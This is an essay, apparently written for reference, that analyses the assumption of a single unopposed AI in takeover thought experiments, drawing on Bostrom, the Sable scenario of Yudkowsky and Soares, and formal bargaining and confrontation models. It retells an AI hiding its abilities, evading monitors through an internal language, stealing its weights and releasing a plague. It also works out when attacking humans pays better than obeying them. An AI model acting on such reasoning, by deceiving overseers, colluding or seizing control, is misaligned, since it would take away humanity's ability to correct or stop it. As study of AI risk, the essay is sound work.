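# The lone unopposed agent in AI takeover thought experiments

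## The lone AI and the passive world in classic takeover stories

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened, so for more than twenty years people have argued about the risk largely through stories. The AI in these stories is much cleverer than any person and is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. In the best-known stories, a single AI also acts without opposition from anything of comparable ability, though readers notice this less. Such a story is a lone-agent scenario. It usually assumes a passive world, in which other AIs, defenders and institutions do not adapt while the AI gains power.

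Several developers now train advanced AI at the same time, so the assumption of a lone AI is worth examining. Some conclusions of the classic stories may depend on it, while others may hold however many AIs there are.

### Three stories

The oldest story, barely two sentences long, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). A well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. As a result, the machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all of the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories.

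The plot contains no second AI and nobody who tries to stop the first. Bostrom had given a reason earlier in the paper. He thought the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" have no rival, because it would plan better than anyone else and could develop technologies that nobody else had, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. He also thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave a competitor very little time to catch up.

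Eleven years later Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, worked out a fuller version. He asked the reader to imagine a superintelligence bent on taking power at a time when it has "as yet no peers", and then described four phases:

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI", a system able to improve its own intelligence. At this stage people still do most of the work.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, so each improvement speeds up the next. It ends this phase with six "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.
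3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and acts docile. It persuades its keepers to connect it to the internet, or hacks its way out, then gathers money and computing power and finds people to do its physical work.
4. **Overt implementation.** Once it is strong enough to drop the secrecy, the AI may open with a strike that wipes out humanity.

People appear in this plot as programmers the AI deceives and workers it hires. The plot mentions machine opposition in only one clause, where the strike also removes "any automatic systems humans have created that could offer intelligent opposition". Katja Grace points out in *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, that Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. On that definition, the AI already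 outmatches everyone else by the end of phase two, before anyone has resisted. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that people had arranged in advance. Elsewhere in the book he argues that the leading project may well outrun all others, and he devotes a chapter to worlds in which none does.

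The most recent of the three stories is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the story chapter by chapter. A company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 AI chips for sixteen hours to work on hard math problems. Overnight, Sable's reasoning drifts into an internal language that the company's alarms can't interpret. Sable arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will make later copies cooperate and hide what they can do. To avoid attention, it also withholds a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which was still unproven when the book came out.

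Galvanic then sells the model to corporate customers. Copies on their networks steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and set up an unwatched copy on 2,000 chips. Sable cannot yet make itself smarter, because it does not know how to redesign itself while keeping its goals. Instead, it breaks into Galvanic and overwrites the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design. Then it spends months gathering money, human helpers and access to laboratories.

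Sable's main worry is now other AI companies. It corrupts their training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chip manufacturing. It cannot reach some military laboratories, which keep their computers off outside networks. Sable therefore decides to weaken humanity while keeping the industry it still needs. It has a specialised copy design a virus that gives people twelve kinds of cancer, eight of them treatable with existing drugs. The world devotes every available AI chip to running Sable-mini, which designs a cure for each patient. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots fill the empty jobs. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings, improves itself into a superintelligence and remakes the planet in a way that no human survives.

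Sable does have competitors, then, but in the plot they are only targets. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal outlet Lawfare, objected that a real Sable might meet billions of highly competent AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares address this objection in the book's online supplement. As Kraus reports it, their answer is that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents could collude and leave humanity out.

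### Three absences

"Nobody fights back" can mean that there are no rival AIs, that no defenders use AI, or that no institution responds, and the stories differ on all three.

| Story | Other AIs of similar ability | Defenders who use AI | Institutions that respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser (2003) | None | None | None |
| Four-phase takeover (2014) | None, by stipulation | Automatic systems, which the strike destroys | None; the AI looks docile until it is too strong to stop |
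| Sable (2025) | Companies and military laboratories that might catch up | A worldwide medical effort, running on Sable-mini | An emergency response to the plague, none to Sable |

A rival AI has its own goals and enough power to contest the outcome, and it may not care about people at all. AI-assisted defenders are people and organisations that use AI to find and repair weaknesses, detect attacks and respond to them. Their AI can be much weaker than the attacker's. Kraus suggests, for example, that cheap and fast language models could read through a stronger system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Institutions such as regulators, courts and armies can act without AI, by closing a data centre or banning a product. A world might easily have five evenly matched AIs and no working regulator, or the reverse. Defenders with AI can still be vulnerable, like the doctors in the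 Sable story, whose enemy wrote the AI they use, even though it is the best on the market.

Kraus also objects to the story's missing institutions. Its world has no meaningful AI regulation, its intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and a plague goes on for years without anyone suspecting an autonomous AI. He finds this unrealistic for 2025 and even less plausible for a society that has lived with AI of Sable's level. But he goes too far in saying that Galvanic does no real safety testing. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of the plot changes the channel AI in Context made for its video of the story, quotes passages from the book in which Galvanic "was diligent in training AIs to avoid escaping" and had checked its methods against earlier models. These safeguards fail when Sable's way of thinking changes.

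Bostrom argues for the world's passivity as well as assuming it. His "treacherous turn" is the moment when an AI that has cooperated while weak becomes strong enough to strike. He pictures decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones hit civilians, engineers respond with smarter systems, and the accidents decline. The public concludes that smarter AI is safer, and by the time this stops being true, the people who warned otherwise have been wrong too often to be taken seriously. Institutions fail to act because they have drawn a reasonable lesson from their evidence. It is a separate question how well this explanation works when other AIs are looking at the same evidence.

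### One AI and unopposed AI

The number of AIs running is a poor guide to the number of agents, because even a million copies of one model can act as a single agent if they share a goal. In the book, Sable is one mind spread over 200,000 chips, "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". AI in Context's video instead has many separate copies, which is closer to how present language models run, and the plot still works because the copies all follow one plan. Bostrom had made a similar point about a billion copies of one program. They could synchronise their memories periodically, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour, and copies with a common goal would avoid many of the coordination problems of human organisations.

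A lone misaligned AI that escapes from its developer still faces plenty of opposition if other companies' systems monitor the networks and the police can cut the power to a data centre. Bostrom himself writes that an agent's ability to shape the future depends partly on how its capabilities compare with those of other agents whose goals conflict with its own. That comparison is more useful for judging a takeover story than the number of AIs in it.

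### Terms for speed and power

Bostrom calls the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days or at most weeks, and a slow one lasts decades. Later writers have mostly shortened the scale, so "slow" now tends to mean years. The speed affects every kind of opposition. Bostrom writes that nations would have time in a slow takeoff to negotiate treaties and build new security systems, but that in a fast one it could be too late to respond before anyone notices anything unusual. Speed also affects the importance of lag, the calendar time by which one developer's systems trail the leader's. A six-month lag matters far more if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts ten years.

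A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to the surroundings, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because only a ruler has to withstand attacks. Opponents could therefore be strong enough to deny an AI world domination and still be unable to prevent a catastrophe. This depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack with those needed to defend.

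*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A dominant superintelligence would qualify, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom allows that even a shared moral code could become a singleton. If its followers had to favour one another and could detect and punish violations, holdouts would have a reason to join, and once everyone had joined, the code could steer the world as a government does. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race.

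"Singleton" describes an outcome, while "lone agent" describes who is acting before the outcome is settled. Many AIs could form a singleton by agreement, and a lone AI could fail to form one. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" also describe outcomes, in which one agent or several, respectively, hold power that no other agent can override.

### What the stories can establish

A thought experiment needs only one coherent case to show that something is possible. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on Bostrom's first story, explains that paperclips suit this purpose because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal seems to carry little danger or emotional weight. The story shows that an AI with an innocuous aim and no malice could destroy humanity. That argument concerns intelligence and values, so the lack of opposition in the story does not weaken it.

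A story must meet a higher standard when it is used as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares do not stand by the details of Sable's rise. SuperSummary reports that they predict only the ending, that humanity has no chance against superintelligent AI if the race to build it continues. They compare the situation to playing chess against the program Stockfish, whose moves nobody can foresee but whose victory is easy to predict. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, criticizes much else in the book but accepts this point and likens humanity to a five-year-old plotting against a parent. Both comparisons leave out any strong ally for the weaker side, since the chess player has no engine to consult and the child has no other adult to help.

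Bostrom claims that a scenario thought up by a human sets only a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could get its way, since the superintelligence would find better plans. He seems right about the planning, but whoever writes a scenario also invents the resistance, and if real resistance were stronger, the bound would no longer hold.

Stories can also correct mistaken beliefs. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* gives as an example the belief that governments would have time to respond effectively once a superintelligence was in use. A story can show how they might run out of time, but a story in which governments never try to respond gives no evidence of how well they would do. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects more broadly that they rely on vague theoretical arguments illustrated with parables.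 This objection carries weight against their forecast, but it doesn't show that a takeover is impossible. More recent scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, include competing developers.

People who grant that some AIs will be misaligned still disagree about what opposition would change, and they hold four main positions:

- One AI would end up alone anyway, because the leader would pull so far ahead that its rivals could no longer oppose it.
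- Many AIs and well-equipped defenders would prevent a takeover, because no single system could overpower all the rest.
- Rival AIs would side with each other against people, because they would gain more from a bargain among themselves than from protecting humans.
- Competition is itself the danger, because it can bring war or gradual disempowerment, a step-by-step replacement of people by AI that ends human influence without a coup or a single culprit.

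## Which steps of the classic argument need an AI without rivals

Without its plots, the classic case for expecting an AI takeover comes down to roughly six claims:

1. Almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown.
2. A capable AI does better by seizing control than by trading with people or obeying their laws.
3. The AI can afford to wait until it is sure to win.
4. One misaligned system is enough.
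5. People get no warning and no second chance.
6. The loser loses everything, and the future serves a single goal.

Some versions of the argument never mention a lone AI. The best known is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), whose steps are listed in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). It argues that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has lost all of its power. Other writers sometimes treat a sudden takeoff, or one concentrated in a single project, as essential to this argument, but Carlsmith says he does not. Because his argument involves more than one misaligned system, it needs some reason other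 than a lone AI why power-seeking by some systems would leave humanity with no power.

### Resources and survival

The claim that an AI will seek resources and resist shutdown goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk from the year before, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to get more energy, matter and computing time, because these help with almost any goal, and "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" along the way. None of this requires the robot to be without rivals. Where the talk mentions competitors, they support the same conclusion, because they exploit an agent's irrational habits and so give it a reason to drop them.

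In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals that almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His arguments for why an agent would try to survive and protect its present goals don't mention rivals, but his example of *unlimited* resource-seeking is a superintelligent singleton with no significant rivals or opposition. Once it can build self-copying space probes, a single launch could claim much of the observable universe, so expansion would be worthwhile even if the extra matter were of little use.

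Bostrom argues that even an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, go on gathering resources for ever to check and recheck the count, as long as doing so had no significant downside for it. A rival creates a downside, because trying to take more resources might start a fight. Bostrom accepts that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and that such strategic considerations "may constitute important qualifications" to his examples.

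Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises this qualification. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly drawn goals. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. Under several precise versions of this definition, the agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power. But Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict the agent's choice. That choice can depend on whether the agent finds most outcomes acceptable and wants protection against the few terrible ones, or finds most outcomes poor and wants a better chance at the few excellent ones. Rivals create such choices all the time, since an AI can often either protect itself from a competitor or gamble on defeating it.

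Absolute power avoids the problem because an agent that can bring about any outcome for certain does at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts a good deal about an AI with a real chance of near-total power, and relatively little about one in a complex multipolar world. He leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all defer to anyone's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings at the same time. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one gets its way only if the others can't stop it.

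### Seizing control instead of trading

Even an AI that wants power might not grab it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate, which are that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. An AI without such values would lack that reason for holding back. It would still have the ordinary reason that it may not get away with it, but that reason depends entirely on others being able to oppose it.

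*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) works out how much opposition people would need. In its model, people and AI bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and each side's fallback is what it would get if the talks failed. People have leverage if the AI depends on their labour and infrastructure, or if they can impose costs on it.

Suppose AI lets people produce ten times as much from the same resources, so that they need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, a bargain that leaves them better off than before AI is possible only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce with all the resources. As AI improves, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so people's leverage shrinks.

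Mohseni mostly treats AI as a single party. A rival AI could increase the losses from a seizure, and customers could leave a misbehaving AI for a competitor, which Mohseni counts as a sanction. The claim that seizing beats trading therefore assumes that nobody can impose large losses on an AI that seizes. Even if rivals make an attack unprofitable, people may still get a bad deal because, as Mohseni points out, a peaceful and efficient bargain can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two sides had never met.

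### When an attack pays

Three values and one probability are enough to describe the AI's choice. Let V be the value to the AI of winning, F the value of trying and failing, and W the value of not attacking. If the chance of success is p, an attack is worth pV + (1 − p)F on average. It beats not attacking when

p > (W − F) / (V − F).

An AI that rates winning at 100, failure at 0 and peace at 50 attacks only if its chance of success is above 50%. If a rival has a 60% chance of overtaking it later and leaving it with nothing, peace is worth only 40% of 50, which is 20, and the threshold drops to 20%.

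The rival's resistance probably also makes an attack harder, so the net effect depends on the numbers. An AI with a 30% chance of success holds back when it is alone, because it needs 50%. With a rival present it needs only 20%, because of what the rival may become later. It therefore attacks if the rival cuts its chance to 25%, but holds back if the rival cuts it to 10%.

| Situation (failure is worth 0) | Winning | Not attacking | Attack pays above |
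|---|---|---|---|
| Peace gives the AI half of what it wants | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| A rival may overtake it | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Same rival, and the AI splits the gains with an ally | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Its developer is certain to delete it | 100 | 0 | any chance at all |

Sharing the gains with an ally lowers V and so raises the threshold. If the AI keeps half, the ally has to more than double the AI's chance of success to be worth having. An AI that is almost as happy with half of everything as with all of it would lose less by sharing, but it would probably also be content with a modest share in peacetime, so it would have less reason to attack. The threshold is lower if the AI can expect to keep something after a failed attempt. For the AI in the top row, keeping something worth 20 would lower the threshold from 50% to 37.5%.

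Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, bases his analysis on the same comparison between cooperation, victory and failure. He argues that an AI with a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating humanity is less threatening than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests, because worse odds also weaken its motive to fight. If nobody can make AI robustly safe, he suggests building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments to narrow the gap between what the AI gains from cooperation and from victory. The example with the rival shows a limit to this approach, since people can't guarantee that another AI will respect the peace they promise.

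The claim that the AI can wait is also a claim about W, because an AI that holds back today can still attack tomorrow. Suppose a lone AI expects its chance of success to reach 95% eventually, with a 10% risk that somebody catches it first. Waiting then gives it a 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% chance of success, so it should strike today only if its chance is already higher than that. This high threshold is why the AIs in Bostrom's four-phase story and the Sable story prepare for so long. Adding the rival with a 60% chance of overtaking it lowers the threshold to about 34%.

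Political scientists know this problem from the study of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies James Fearon's 1995 account of why rational states fight to states racing towards superintelligence. War is wasteful, so a state with an 80% chance of winning should be able to settle for roughly 80% of what is in dispute. Such settlements can fail when the sides hide their strength or cannot commit to keeping the terms. Mohseni draws on the same theory in noting that a side growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's terms later, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it still can.

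In a lone-agent scenario, the AI is growing stronger, so it benefits from waiting, while people have a reason to act early. An AI whose competitor is about to pull ahead has the same reason to act early as people do in that scenario. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects conflict between people and AIs of broadly human ability for similar reasons, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A summary of his argument, also titled *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, adds that when both sides expect power to shift, they also expect the terms of any peace to change.

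### The 2026 confrontation model

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) is the fullest formal treatment of an AI's choice between obeying and attacking. Its model has one AI and one human authority. In each time step, the AI earns a reward of 1, and the authority may shut it down permanently. At any point the AI can "confront" the authority, which carries a one-off penalty and permanently ends the risk of shutdown. A discount factor measures the AI's patience. At 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its value for every step the AI waits for it.

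With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, obedience is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), about 50.25. Freedom from the next step onwards is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99), which is 99. The AI therefore gains from a confrontation if it loses less than 48.75 in the process, the equivalent of nearly 49 steps of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk per step, that limit falls to about 3.74.

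Saklakov also argues, less formally, that peace is unstable whenever the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, because they would expect the confrontation and try to shut the AI down first. He overstates his case in places. In one proposition he claims that almost every misaligned AI would want to confront people, but his own table includes a very patient AI that would not, because confrontation has a cost of 50.

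Two of Saklakov's assumptions make the world passive: confrontation always succeeds, and waiting improves neither the AI's odds nor its costs. The AI therefore attacks immediately or never. This rules out failed attacks and patient plots, and with them most of what rivals would affect. For several AIs, Saklakov conjectures that if even one would lose nothing by seizing power, it could set off an arms race or a conflict that draws in the rest. He mentions that one AI might strike first to preempt another, that AIs might collude, and that people might play them off against each other, but he leaves the analysis to future work.

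Suppose we crudely extend his formula by adding a rival AI that has a 1% chance per step of destroying the first one. This lowers the value of obedience to about 33.7. If confrontation would also eliminate the rival, the largest loss the AI should accept to confront humans rises from 48.75 to about 65. If the rival would survive and remain just as dangerous, that figure falls to about 16. A rival can therefore make takeover more attractive or much less attractive, depending on whether the takeover eliminates it.

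### One misaligned system

If there is only one AI, the outcome depends on its goals. Suppose training leaves any given AI misaligned with a probability of 10%. With ten AIs and independent risks, the chance that at least one is misaligned rises to 65%, while the chance that all ten are misaligned is one in ten billion. The relevant figure is 65% if a single misaligned AI can defeat the others and everyone else, and one in ten billion if a takeover needs all ten. AIs with similar training would probably be misaligned together, and if their risks were perfectly correlated, both figures would be 10%.

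"One is enough" can mean that one AI is enough to break the peace, to cause destruction or to take over. Saklakov's conjecture is about breaking the peace, which is much easier than defeating everybody. Destruction is also easier than domination. Only the claim about takeover requires the other AIs to be absent, weak or unwilling to resist.

### Warnings and second chances

In a lone-agent scenario, only one AI has to stay hidden until it is ready, and its first takeover attempt succeeds. If there are many AIs, all of them have to stay hidden, including the impatient and incompetent ones.

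There is an argument that many of them would not manage it. Unlimited maximisers with different goals threaten each other as much as they threaten people, since only one of them can fill the universe with its favourite object. Every new AI is another competitor, and so is every new version of the same AI if its developer has changed its goals. Waiting makes an AI stronger, but it also gives more competitors time to appear.

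Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and that this chance doubles every year. If it succeeded, it would then have to beat three other AIs, each as strong as itself, so its overall chance is 0.5%. If the number of contenders grows by half each year, waiting five years raises the overall chance to about 2%. If the number triples each year, waiting only lowers the AI's chance, so its best time to attack is now. An AI that improves slowly has the most reason to be reckless. There would then be a series of clumsy, failed attempts long before a competent one, and people could tighten their security after each. AIs might also report each other's plots, which would earn them trust and remove a competitor.

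The threshold formula shows a weakness in this argument. An AI that rates victory at 100 and failure at 0 will attack with a 0.5% chance of winning only if not attacking is worth less than 0.5 to it. Any AI that gets even a small part of what it wants from peace would do better not to attack. The argument works best for a model that is about to be replaced by a successor with different goals, because such a model has almost nothing to lose. The argument also assumes that the AIs could not agree to divide the winnings.

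Even if early attempts happen, people may not survive them. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. A failed attempt can also kill a great many people, and an AI in a hurry may well choose cruder weapons than a patient one. Both people and the remaining AIs can learn from a failure. One of these AIs might even arrange for a competitor to make a medium-sized attack, so that frightened governments would stop new AIs from appearing while it carried on with its own plans.

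The "no warning" step requires either a lone AI or a population of AIs that all hold back from early attempts. The "no second chance" step is easier to satisfy, because it requires only one early attempt that does irreversible damage.

### One winner, one goal

The last claim combines two predictions, one about the AIs and one about people. If one agent wins outright and nobody can contest its decisions afterwards, it follows easily that the future will serve a single goal. This no longer follows if there are several powerful AIs, and Bostrom describes a way in which they might share. An agent could make honouring its earlier commitments one of its final goals, and let others verify that it had done so. Agents able to change their goals this openly could enforce deals among themselves. A paperclip maker and a pencil maker could then divide the available matter, or both adopt a goal that gives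 some weight to each product. Bostrom also notes that an agent can lose without being defeated in war, because if it starts late, its competitors may already have claimed every resource within reach.

The number of winning AIs makes much less difference to what happens to people. A treaty between the paperclip maker and the pencil maker reserves nothing for people, who are not party to it. On Mohseni's account, people keep what they had before AI only if the AIs need them, fear the damage people can do, or care about them. Ten AIs that share the planet peacefully could meet none of these conditions, just as a single AI could.

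## The view that one AI would end up with no rivals

Many people who expect several companies to build advanced AI still expect only one AI to matter in the end. On this view, the leader starts out with rivals, outgrows them and then stops anyone else from catching up. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, calls a version of this view "AI monotheism" and notes that much of the talk about a national AI race, and much of the case for investing in AI companies, assumes it. The writers who developed the idea argued for it, which required showing that AI would speed up its own improvement, that the gains would stay inside one project, and that a lead in intelligence would bring power over everyone else.

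### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument starts with a 1965 passage by the British statistician I. J. Good, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

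Good simplifies by describing a single machine, and he compares machines only with people. If two companies each built an ultraintelligent machine in the same month, his reasoning would apply to both, and there would be two intelligence explosions. Yudkowsky treats the number of winners as a separate problem in *New report*, an outline of his 2013 paper on the economics of intelligence explosions. He distinguishes a "local" explosion, which happens inside one project, from a "global" one, which involves the whole economy.

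### Could one project outrun the world?

Yudkowsky had defended the local version in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean an AI's explosive self-improvement. As Hanson read Yudkowsky, this could take a single AI from weak and unnoticed to world domination within a few weeks.

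Yudkowsky's first reason was feedback. People have built better and better computers, but always with the same brains. Once an AI does its own design work, each improvement also improves the designer. He compared this to reinvesting the payments from a bond instead of just collecting them. He expected the process to either fizzle out or run away, like a nuclear chain reaction. He also thought modest changes in design could have huge effects, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

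He argued that the gains would stay in one place because AI designs at the time varied. Two AIs with different architectures would form their concepts of an apple in what amount to different languages. Neither could copy what the other had learned, and a change to one system's source code would be useless to the other. Each AI would therefore keep its own improvements and any further improvements they led to.

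Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps its best improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and had not displaced anybody. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 2001) had already grouped the local explosion with space colonies, as dreams of a place that hardly depends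 on the rest of the world.

Hanson expected AI to need the same kind of community. Developers would share standards and trade "content", the many small pieces of knowledge inside a system, so the whole AI sector might grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. Twenty brilliant insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it about a millionfold. Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough, because an AI that starts out less able than one person, in a world of billions of people, would need a factor of about ten billion, or 33 doublings. Leaks would further narrow the gaps between projects, and nervous competitors could buy shares in each other.

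Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had never closed, because his tools got better while his researchers' brains stayed the same. He also said that his own argument would hold if the takeoff lasted two years instead of a few weeks. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". In the two-year version, then, the AI's speed would leave it unopposed only if the project also stayed secret or outsiders failed to act on what they learned.

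Later developments have only partly supported each man's theory. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, yet developers built today's language models in much this way, and one model can do many different jobs, as Yudkowsky expected. But these models learned from an immense stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's insistence that an AI would have to inherit much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that gains stay local has held up worst. The leading developers use similar architectures and hire each other's researchers, so a good idea can move from one company to the next. Anyone defending his conclusion today has to argue from secrecy or the cost of computing power.

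Yudkowsky concluded that one AI would end up with no rivals, but his pessimism doesn't depend entirely on that conclusion. He argued that even if many AIs traded improvements, human brains couldn't use them, so people would be like a country that can't adopt new technology. He thought the AIs could easily agree to cut out such slow and useless partners. Hanson disagreed because he thought AIs would want to preserve the laws and property rights that kept the peace among them.

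### Takeoff time against the gap between projects

Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. In past races for strategically important technologies, the runner-up has typically trailed the leader by a few months to a few years. If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the next project begins, leaving one winner. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time and none will get far enough ahead to be the only winner. A takeoff of some months or a few years could produce either outcome.

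Bostrom thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a moderate or fast one. He argued that an AI improves at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of further progress. He expected the difficulty to fall, and the effort to jump after the "crossover", the point at which most of it comes from the AI itself. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group notes on this part of his book, calls the argument one of the book's most controversial and disagrees with it. Bostrom believed that growth after the crossover made a decisive lead for the front-runner more likely even if the takeoff was not fast.

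How far a leading AI project is ahead of its rivals depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable as the runner-up, but if it doubles once a year, the leader is only about 40% ahead. In both cases the ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does. The ratio grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last, because the leader then reaches the shorter doublings first. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether growth would speed up in this way. Hanson thought that the many feedback loops in an economy usually add up to steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Yudkowsky expected the capability of a self-improving AI to grow faster than exponentially.

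In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Grace (2014) adds that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast, in which case the leader would reach the crossover with competitors close behind.

Bostrom also concludes that there would be a single winner, but his conclusion depends on the speed of takeoff and the size of the gap between developers. He stipulates a single winner only in the four-phase story, where he gives the AI no peers. Measurements of the gaps between today's developers are relevant to his comparison of takeoff speed with the size of the gap, as is Ajeya Cotra's 2026 argument that leads may widen.

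### Would an AI use its lead?

An agent with a decisive advantage might not use it, and the best-known precedent suggests restraint. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some prominent people, including John von Neumann and at times Bertrand Russell, favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Baruch Plan of 1946 offered a gentler route to one global authority, through an international agency that would control nuclear weapons and in which no great power would have a veto. Stalin saw that the American side could outvote him and rejected the plan, and the United States then let its monopoly lapse.

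Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* sets out why Bostrom expected an AI to be less restrained. Governments fear losing what they have, so they won't stake all of it on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. People who seize power must also worry about their own side, since part of a 60% majority can later turn against the rest, while a single AI has no factions. Finally, an attack on twenty Soviet cities would have been monstrous and expensive, but a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

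How strongly these reasons apply depends on the AI. An AI that would be almost as happy with half of the world's resources as with all of them has the same reason for caution as a government. Copies of a model could form factions if their goals drifted apart. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an unfriendly AI that gets 10 points for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If a failed attempt scores nothing, trying to take over has the higher expected score whenever the chance of success is above 1%. But he was describing an AI that already had a decisive first-mover advantage, so his numbers help to explain why it would use that advantage but not how it got it.

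### Continuous progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known advocate of a takeoff without a sudden jump. He expects many competing developers to be using AI slightly worse than superintelligence before superintelligence arrives, so the world would already have changed a great deal by then. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is confusing because a slow takeoff transforms the economy sooner than a fast one, while AI systems are still fairly weak.

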